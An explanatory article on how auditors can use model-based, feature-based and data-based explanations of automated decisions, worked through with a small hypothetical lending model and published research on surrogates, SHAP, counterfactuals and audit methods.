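# Explaining machine learning decisions by comparison cases: how data-based explanations work and what they tell an auditor

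## Three ways to explain an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of computer models. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use such models to decide individual cases, or to advise the people who do. The person affected and whoever supervises the system often want to know why a case came out as it did. Most explanation methods follow one of three strategies. A model-based explanation describes the general rule that the model applies. A feature-based explanation identifies which parts of the input moved the output, or which changes to them would alter it. A data-based explanation, which many authors call example-based or case-based, points to examples in the data from which the model learned.

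### A small lending model

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. It takes a description of a case, such as an applicant's income and payment record, and returns an output, such as a score. Developers do not choose the parameters by hand. They collect past cases with known outcomes, the training data, and run a procedure that searches for the parameter values with the smallest average error on those cases. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, a paper on explaining models through their training examples, write the result of that search as

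θ* = arg min_θ (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and z₁ to zₙ are the training examples, each a description with its true outcome. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example. After training, most kinds of model use only θ* and the new case. The training examples influenced the parameters, but the model does not look them up again.

A hypothetical lender has records of six past applicants, A to F. Training on these records produced a simple rule. An applicant's score is their income in tens of thousands minus twice their number of missed payments, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or above.

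| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Outcome | Score | Rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 1 | repaid | 1.0 | approve |
| B | 32,000 | 1 | repaid | 1.2 | approve |
| C | 16,000 | 2 | defaulted | −2.4 | refuse |
| D | 15,000 | 2 | defaulted | −2.5 | refuse |
| E | 60,000 | 1 | repaid | 4.0 | approve |
| F | 20,000 | 3 | defaulted | −4.0 | refuse |
| Q (new) | 30,000 | 2 | not yet known | −1.0 | refuse |

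The rule fits the past borrowers perfectly, since everyone who repaid scores above zero and everyone who defaulted scores below it. Q, the new applicant, scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

Explaining a rule that fits on one line takes no special method, but most models in current use are far larger. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators should handle this problem, says that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. It also cites work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. If a lender handed over every parameter of a large neural network, the recipient would still not know why Q did not get the loan.

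### What an auditor asks

An auditor is anyone outside the development team who must judge whether a system's decisions are sound, fair or lawful. That includes a bank supervisor, a court's expert and a firm's own review department. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats auditors as a separate audience from the staff who use a system and the people it affects. Auditors generally need more technical detail than customers do, and they also ask about more than one decision at a time.

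They ask four questions: what rule the system applies, why a given case came out as it did, whether the system treats like cases alike, and whether the data behind it were sound. A lending case raised all four. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including its use of AI models. On the rule, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that the company had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically denied applications because of immigration status. On individual outcomes, it alleged that Earnest sent applicants inaccurate refusal notices, so they could not understand their own creditworthiness. On like treatment, it alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule burdens one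 group more heavily without mentioning that group. One input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than White applicants. On the data, the office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations.

The firm that runs a model may be no more able to answer than the auditor. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's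 own assurances about safety. The sample was small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire. The firms were also describing themselves, so the results are, if anything, likely to be flattering.

### The three strategies

Several sources divide explanations into three broadly similar groups, though they differ in detail. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers define the properties of explanations and finds that most explanations are function-based, feature-attribution or example-based. *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (Nematov, 2024) distinguishes model-based, feature-based and example-based methods.

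What marks out a function-based explanation, for Subhash and colleagues, is that one can run it. Feed it a case and it returns a prediction, which an auditor can compare with the model's own. Their category takes in models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Nematov's model-based category is narrower and consists of surrogates, which are simple models that someone has trained to imitate a complex one. The lending rule needs no surrogate, so a model-based explanation of Q's refusal can just state it:

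*The lender approves applicants whose income in tens of thousands is at least twice their number of missed payments, and Q's 3 is less than the required 4.*

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its role in the output. With K features there are K numbers, and Subhash and colleagues point out that such a list does not by itself let anyone predict the output for a new case. For Q the list has two entries, plus three for income and minus four for missed payments:

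*Q's two missed payments took four points off the score, which outweighed the three points that income added.*

A related style, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would reverse the decision. With one missed payment instead of two, Q would have scored +1 and got the loan.

Data-based explanation leaves the formula aside and turns to the lender's records:

*Two past applicants with two missed payments, C and D, both defaulted.*

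That is true, and many people would find it persuasive. But C and D earned about half as much as Q, while applicant A earned the same as Q, had one fewer missed payment, and repaid. Whether A or C is the better comparison depends on how you measure similarity, and a reader can't tell from the sentence about C and D that anyone made a choice.

When each applicant is described by two numbers, the choice of what counts as similar is at least visible. It is much harder to see with photographs or text, because two images can differ in nearly every pixel and show the same thing. Methods for such data therefore often compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent inputs internally after its layers have processed the raw data. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes one common version, which takes the values in the network's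 last hidden layer for two inputs and measures the straight-line distance between the two lists. This is useful because what counts as similar then depends partly on the model, whereas distance between raw inputs reveals something about the data but little about how the model works.

A past case can also be relevant to a decision for reasons other than similarity. Nematov's definition of example-based methods includes methods that estimate how important each training example was to an outcome, and methods that pick representative examples to give an overview of the model. An unusual case that resembles no other may have affected the model's parameters much more than a case that closely resembles Q.

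The main argument for data-based explanations is that the other strategies don't trace errors back to the training data. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It wrongly predicts that a woman with a bachelor's degree does not. Standard feature-based tools show that her gender and unmarried status contributed most to the error, which is useful but does not explain why the model has that bias. The paper's system, GOPHER, looks for groups of training records whose removal would make the model less biased. One such group was married men who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. Their records gave household income instead of personal income, which linked being a married man to high earnings. An auditor checking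 whether the data were sound needs this kind of finding, which a ranking of features cannot provide.

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, a paper arguing against case-based explanation, relates the strategies geometrically. Dodge says an explanation can draw on the decision boundary, the instance to be explained, and the training data. In the lender example, each possible applicant is a point on a chart of income against missed payments. The boundary is the line where income in tens of thousands equals twice the number of missed payments, the instance is point Q, and the training data are points A to F. Model-based explanation describes the line. A counterfactual shows how far Q would have to move to cross the line. Case-based explanation relates Q to the other points and, Dodge complains, makes essentially no use of the line. Dodge's scheme matches the three strategies only roughly. Dodge treats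 a general list of how strongly each feature affects decisions as a description of the boundary, whereas Subhash and colleagues would class it as feature attribution.

Other authors divide the field differently. Pradhan and colleagues recognise two kinds of explanation and count surrogates as feature-based. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep input features and training data but make the model's internal components, such as single neurons or layers, the third category. They argue that research on all three uses much the same techniques. The ICO sorts explanations by purpose into six types, one of which covers who is responsible for the system. Explanations can also be sorted by scope. A local explanation concerns one decision and a global one concerns the model's general behaviour, and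 each of the three strategies has both forms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think global explanations matter more to regulators and local ones to customers, but an auditor reviewing a disputed refusal will want both.

Researchers disagree about how to classify counterfactuals. Nematov and colleagues regard them as essentially feature-based, since the altered applicant is imaginary and is used to show which values counted. Poché and colleagues accept them as examples if the comparison case is a real one from the training data. For Q that would be A, the closest past applicant with the opposite outcome. The distinction matters because saying that Q would have got the loan with one missed payment is a claim about the model, whereas A's one missed payment and later repayment are facts about a person.

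### Faithfulness and justification

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Subhash and colleagues, who also call it fidelity, warn that someone who relies on an unfaithful explanation will draw wrong conclusions about the model and may act on them. Suppose a consultant summarises the lending model as "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments". The summary gives the same verdict as the model for all seven applicants in the table, so an auditor who checked it against the lender's files would find nothing wrong. Yet the model would approve someone who earns 50,000 and has missed two payments, with a score of +1, and it would refuse someone who earns 15,000 and has missed only one.

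Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe two known limits of explanation techniques. Misleading explanations can look plausible, and there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

Data-based explanations have a version of this problem too. C and D defaulted regardless of which model the lender uses, so the sentence about them would still be true if a very different model had refused Q. Nematov makes a similar objection to methods that choose representative examples from the data and their true outcomes without using the model, arguing that the results describe the data and are not faithful to the model. Researchers disagree about whether case-based explanation can be sound at all for a model that does not decide by comparing cases, and Dodge is firmly sceptical.

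A justification is a set of grounds for defending a decision, whether or not those grounds produced it. Dodge distinguishes a justification from a reason with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he is supposed to have replied, "That's where the money is." This describes banks without stating his reason for robbing them, which "I wanted the money in the bank" would have done. To justify the robbery, he would have had to show why it was good for him to want to rob banks, and neither answer does that.

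So an explanation can be faithful without justifying the decision. If the allegation against Earnest is right, telling applicants that it turned them down because of their immigration status would have been accurate but would not have defended the refusals. A lender can also justify a decision without describing how the model reached it. It might defend refusing Q by pointing to the defaults of C and D, and a reviewer might accept that as a reasonable ground for caution, although the model only subtracted four from three. The ICO's guidance does not separate these two aims. It describes the primary aim of explaining a decision as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected, and then asks organisations to make the reasoning behind the outcome clear. An organisation cannot do both with the same explanation if the model reached its result on grounds other than those that would best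 defend it.

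## Model-based explanations: describing the rule with a simpler model

When a model is too large to read or its owner keeps it secret, an auditor who wants a general statement of its rule usually has to settle for a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original.

### Building a surrogate

The auditor collects a set of inputs, runs each one through the complex model, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this "oracle coaching". The only difference from ordinary training is that the simple model learns to predict the complex model's output instead of the real outcome, such as whether applicant C defaulted.

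The simple model is usually a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), a short list of if-then rules, or a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A standard tree-fitting procedure tries every possible question about every input and keeps the one that best separates the original model's decisions. It repeats this search within each resulting group, and stops dividing a group when all its cases have the same decision or it is too small to split.

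Suppose an auditor cannot see the lender's formula and has only its decisions on the seven applicants. No income threshold can separate the approvals from the refusals, because the model approves A and refuses Q, who earn the same. Asking whether an applicant has missed two or more payments separates the two groups perfectly, so the procedure stops after one question. The resulting surrogate refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, which is the same rule as the consultant's summary.

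When the outputs are verdicts, fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. Here it is 7 out of 7. When the outputs are scores, researchers often use R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always guessing the average score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare outputs this way, the earliest from 1995. It notes that some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each verdict when one is rare. If a lender refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has an overall fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals.

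A perfect score on seven files doesn't mean much either, since the surrogate is still wrong about the applicant with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments. To see how common such errors are, the auditor could invent 24 applicants, with incomes from 10,000 to 60,000 in steps of 10,000 and zero to three missed payments. The surrogate agrees with the model on 19 of them, or 79%. Among the six who, like Q, have two missed payments, it agrees on three.

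If the lender releases scores instead of only its decisions, the auditor can recover the formula exactly by fitting a linear model to the scores of just A, B and C. The formula gives one point per 10,000 of income and subtracts two per missed payment. This works because the lender's model is also linear.

These are all global surrogates, meant to approximate the model everywhere. A local surrogate approximates it only near one case. To explain Q's refusal, the auditor would invent applicants who differ slightly from Q, query the model about them, and fit a linear model that gives the closest ones the most weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that either kind of approximation requires stating the region it covers and the family of simple models it comes from. If the original model is simple enough to read, the auditor doesn't need a surrogate.

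### An audit of four scoring systems

Outsiders often can't query a model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) designed an audit that needs only a file of past cases, with each case's score, what happened afterwards, and some of the inputs. They trained two models on each file. The mimic model learned to reproduce the scores (known as distillation), and the outcome model learned to predict what actually happened. Both were additive, so each input has its own curve showing how much it adds to the total. The auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's to see where the scoring system assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

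They first tried the method on scores whose make-up they knew. One score predicted weapon possession in New York police stops. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one point for each of two other circumstances. The mimic model recovered those three numbers and gave every other input zero. For a Chicago police risk score, the file held 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic model gave the other eight, including race and sex, no importance, even though those inputs helped the outcome model make its predictions.

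They then studied systems whose workings they did not know. For the online lender Lending Club, they used loans issued between 2007 and 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The effect was much smaller in the mimic, which could mean that the company was slow to update its scoring.

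COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was harder to mimic. The mimic rated African American defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. But no mimic fitted well, and even a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses. To test this, they checked whether the two models tended to make errors on the same people, as they should if a missing input affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems.

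This weakens the finding about race, since race in the mimic may be a proxy for whatever inputs were missing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made a similar objection to an analysis by ProPublica, the news organisation that had compiled the file. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a mimic that uses race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. The Chicago result suggests that an auditor can use a mimic to distinguish used from unused inputs when the file contains all the inputs that the system used, but an auditor often can't be sure that it does.

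Limited access still restricts what a regulator can test. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which revisits an audit of Amazon's recommendations, Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act lets regulators observe a system's outputs on fixed data but not obtain predictions for new inputs. Such a regulator could build a mimic and test it on held-back files, but could not invent an applicant with 50,000 and two missed payments and see what the system predicts.

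### What a fidelity score leaves out

A surrogate's average error can hide the places where it fails, and for a local surrogate these may include the case it explains. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on artificial data and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. For each point, he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random inputs around it and tested the surrogate on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, so they barely affected the average.

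A surrogate can also match the model less closely for some groups of people than for others. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes. Subhash and colleagues treat even accuracy across groups as a separate property, homogeneity, and consider it a fairness issue when explanations are less accurate for some demographic groups.

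Even a surrogate that predicts the model's answers well may rely on different variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of simplifying random forests, on 67 real data sets and 11 simulations, and checked whether the simple model gave the same predictions as the forest and used the same variables. No method was best at everything. In one simulation, where the outcome depended on a combination of two variables, the method that matched the forest's predictions most closely was poor at matching the variables the forest used. Another method, which picks the most typical tree in the forest, matched the variables best on the real data, but its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's when the output was a number.

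Surrogates can also be too long to understand. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could only send inputs and receive predictions. Its surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for one that an analyst had specified, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42. Both are far more than the handful of rules that a person can follow at a time.

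Such surrogates can still be useful to a computer. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor that worked backwards, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. The test was fairly easy, since the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described real but small quirks of the models. An auditor would need to run that kind of check before acting on the reports.

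### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that surrogates are more like scientific models than everyday explanations. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales when high precision matters. Engineers can use it safely because they know roughly what its limits are. Someone who receives a surrogate usually doesn't know its limits, so most methods produce explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

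Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. For the missed-payments rule, the verdicts on the seven applicants are known to match, and the verdict on the applicant with 50,000 is known not to. Nearly everything else is unchecked until the auditor queries the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that experts who know these limits can use a surrogate to answer "what if" questions, but they doubt that it is much use to the person whose loan the lender refused.

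In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) accept the comparison and try to make surrogates more like good theories. They start from constructive empiricism, the view that a theory must fit everything observed but need not be true about what nobody can observe. Their surrogate must agree with every recorded output of the model. When a new output contradicts it, the maintainers revise it by a documented procedure, and auditors can inspect the whole history. The approval of the applicant with an income of 50,000 would therefore force a change, perhaps to "refuse at two or more missed payments unless income is at least 50,000". That rule fits all eight known verdicts but is still wrong about an applicant with an income of 45,000 and two missed payments, who scores +0.5.

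Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can fit the record perfectly yet work differently inside. They also assume that the model stays fixed, but companies such as Lending Club update theirs periodically. After an update, the old record describes a model that no longer makes the decisions.

### Using a readable model instead

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin thinks developers should build a model that people can read in the first place, whether it works by rules or, as some do, by comparing cases. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

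Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as loan files, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Other results mostly support this view. A common measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. On the Lending Club data, Tan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.69 from a linear model and 0.68 from a random forest. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression did slightly better than a neural network. But *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a readable model less accurate, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.917 for the opaque model, and concluded that an opaque model with good explanations was a reasonable choice there. The difference in accuracy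 varies with the data, so an auditor can ask a firm to show that it measured it.

The readable model has to be trained on real outcomes, though, because a surrogate doesn't predict them as well. On medical insurance data, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate matched a neural network closely, with an R² of 0.92. Its R² for actual costs was only 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

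But auditors rarely get to choose the model. Rudin concedes that a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to replace its product with three rules anyone could copy.

### Checking the rule

Once an auditor has a general rule, from a surrogate or from the model itself, they can compare it with the law and the firm's own policy. If Earnest did automatically deny applicants because of their immigration status, as Massachusetts alleged, a tree fitted to its decisions might well have split first on immigration status. The auditor would then want to check that lead by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in immigration status. A surrogate with no objectionable rule also needs checking, because it is reassuring only about the kinds of applicant on which someone tested it.

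Even the exact formula doesn't show where the rule came from. The lender's model takes off two points for each missed payment, at every level of income. But only three of the six past borrowers, C, D and F, had missed two or more payments, and none of them earned more than 20,000. Q earns 30,000. The auditor can learn only from the records that the lender has never seen how someone like Q repays a loan.

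## Feature-based explanations: which parts of the input counted

Applicant Q can ask what went wrong without knowing the lender's whole rule. A feature-based explanation, whether an attribution or a counterfactual, covers only the link between the recorded facts about Q and the refusal.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings. It measures the score against a baseline, which is a reference case or group of cases, such as an all-black image or the average row of a table. Chen and colleagues point out that the baseline is sometimes implicit.

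Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for input j, out of d inputs, as

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have Q's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in that average when input j switches from the baseline's values to Q's. That change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the first bracket weights each change to make the sum an average over every possible order of switching.

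The baseline is A to F, whose average score is −0.45. If all six had Q's income but kept their own missed payments, the average would be −0.33. If they had Q's two missed payments but kept their own incomes, it would be −1.12. With both changes, they would all match Q and score −1. Changing income therefore adds 0.12 and changing missed payments subtracts 0.67, whichever is changed first, because the lender's rule adds its two parts together.

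The average plus the contributions gives Q's score: −0.45 + 0.12 − 0.67 = −1. This property is called completeness. It holds for any baseline, but the contributions themselves change:

| Baseline | Its average score | Income | Missed payments | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six past borrowers | −0.45 | +0.12 | −0.67 | −1 |
| The three who repaid (A, B, E) | +2.07 | −1.07 | −2.00 | −1 |
| The three who defaulted (C, D, F) | −2.97 | +1.30 | +0.67 | −1 |
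| Someone with no income and no missed payments | 0 | +3.00 | −4.00 | −1 |

Every row is correct, so a lender could publish whichever it preferred. Q's income counts against the application when Q is compared with the people who repaid. Compared with the people who defaulted, even Q's two missed payments count in Q's favour, but a third would lower the score, so a plus sign does not mean that more of that input raises the score.

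The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. SHAP normally explains the score, even when the applicant cares about the verdict. If an auditor explains the verdict instead, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the baseline's approval rate is 0.5. Missed payments subtract 0.42 from it, and Q's income of 30,000, which slightly raised the score, now subtracts 0.08. The order in which the features are replaced now matters. Giving all six borrowers Q's income first still leaves three approvals. Giving them Q's missed payments first leaves only E approved, and then giving them Q's income removes that approval too.

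Attributions can also change when a lender retrains its model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied inputs that vary together, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Random choices during training can lead a model to rely mostly on one or the other and predict about equally well. They proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Rankings were unstable in this way for 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models gives a stable ranking, but it contains ties and no longer describes the model that refused Q. An auditor who cares only about that model can accept the instability, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the ranking as a finding about what makes borrowers default.

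### Changes that would reverse the decision

Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. If only one input may change, Q needed either one fewer missed payment or an income of 40,000. Which change is smaller depends on how much income counts as equal to one missed payment, and the lender's rule doesn't specify that.

Suppose both inputs may change. If a difference of 10,000 in income counts as much as a difference of one missed payment, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 32,000 and 1.6 missed payments. If a difference of 1,000 in income counts as much as one missed payment, the nearest has an income of 30,025 and about 1.5 missed payments. Nobody can miss a fraction of a payment, so a useful search has to exclude impossible applicants.

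In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish using counterfactuals for recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from using them to contest the decision already made. For recourse, the change has to be something the person can do. Q might be able to earn 40,000 one day but can't undo a missed payment. To contest a decision, people usually need to know about features that should not have counted, such as race or age, most of which they cannot change.

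In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant called Kenji would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even if a computer ranks the one about experience as the smaller change. But an employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose will probably prefer the one about experience.

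Testing the forbidden features one at a time isn't enough either. A rejected woman of color might still have been rejected if only her race or only her gender were different, but hired if she were a white man. Ten yes-or-no features can be changed in 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to try on the model, so that at least the employer doesn't decide which ones are tested.

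### How many queries an explanation saves

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular input can test this by sending the model invented cases. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations reduce the number of cases needed. They assumed that the auditor knows the type of model but not its parameters, and receives a decision and an explanation for each case.

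They test feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different verdicts. The lender's model is sensitive to missed payments, because it refuses Q but approves A, who has the same income. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs that differ only in the feature. If 1% of such pairs get different verdicts, about 300 tries give a 95% chance of finding one.

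For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to show the relative weights of the inputs. The shortest path to the classifier's straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. From Q to the nearest approved applicant, income rises by 0.2 (in tens of thousands) and missed payments fall by 0.4, which matches the ratio of the rule's weights, +1 and −2. An input that the model ignored would not change. This works only when all the inputs may change together. A counterfactual that changes only missed payments, such as "one missed payment fewer", gives the auditor no information about income.

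An anchor is a range of inputs around a case within which all or nearly all cases get the same verdict. One anchor for Q is "income under 40,000 and two or more missed payments". An accurate anchor can still be useless if it covers only cases whose verdict the auditor could already infer. Yadav and colleagues found that in the worst case an auditor using anchors needs about as many queries as one without explanations. Typical anchors did better. On census data about income, they let the auditor estimate a model's weights more accurately with fewer than half the queries.

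For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the verdict. If the suspect feature appears on the path, the auditor stops. If it doesn't, the auditor changes one of the answers so that the next case follows another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the average was far lower. In a tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. The comparison slightly favors path explanations, because a tree can include a question about sex whose answer doesn't change any verdict, whereas a random pair counts only if the verdict changes.

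Counterfactuals do best because they show the direction of the boundary, but this works only if the boundary is straight, the counterfactual is the nearest one, and the model's owner is honest. An auditor can check a counterfactual by submitting it as a new case and then sampling for a closer one. But if the owner answers every query from a different model, the auditor can't detect this, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party.

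### What attributions can't establish about complex models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attribution reveals about a more flexible model. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method attributes each effect as if it stood alone.

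The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with a simple bent shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Formally,

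specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. A coin flip has 0.5 for each.

If a lender scores people on income alone, completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. That difference is the same whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income. With several inputs, one can still change how a model behaves far from the case until its attribution matches that of a model with the opposite behaviour near the case.

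The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's rule if the auditor knows the rule is linear. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

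Auditors with a specific question can often skip the attribution and test the model directly. One query is enough to find out whether Q would have got the loan with one missed payment. Ruling out sensitivity across a range of values takes more work and requires a limit on how fast the output can change. For one such limit and ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They count a model as sensitive if a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the auditor has to choose a few inputs to test. A regulator who can't submit new cases can't use this method.

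Günther and colleagues propose an easier test, which many explanations still fail. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone would allow. SHAP explanations are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth, but for trees of unlimited depth they rule out nothing, however many the auditor collects. A counterfactual is informative even for very flexible models if it is the nearest one, because every closer case must then get the original prediction. In practice, search programs find a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

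This test is strict in one respect, since it covers only what an explanation rules out for certain. Günther and colleagues leave open whether explanations could make some models more probable than others. Still, their results fit those of Yadav and colleagues, whose auditor could learn so much from one counterfactual only because the auditor already knew the model was linear. It makes sense for an auditor to ask what kind of model a firm uses, and how complex it is, before asking for explanations of the model's decisions.

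### Showing that a decision was wrong

Even an accurate account of how a model behaves may not show that the model made a mistake about Q. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts on file, was above the lender's threshold.

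Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the tree is probably wrong about one of the two requests, but it could be the larger one, in which case the refusal was correct. They prove that this problem is general: when an explanation from counterfactuals, anchors or LIME, a popular local surrogate, conflicts with sound common sense about lending, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case. They do not prove a similar theorem for SHAP, though they suggest in passing that a related Shapley method would be even less reliable, because it depends on the model's output for cases far from the disputed one.

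Discrimination is an exception, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If changing only Q's race would have reversed the refusal, Q has grounds for complaint whether or not Q would have repaid the loan.

For other complaints, they identify three kinds of evidence that are relevant to the decision itself: errors in the person's data, relevant facts that the model never received, and disagreement among equally good models. A counterfactual can help with data errors. If one of Q's missed payments is a clerical error, correcting it would get Q approved, so Q has good reason to check that record.

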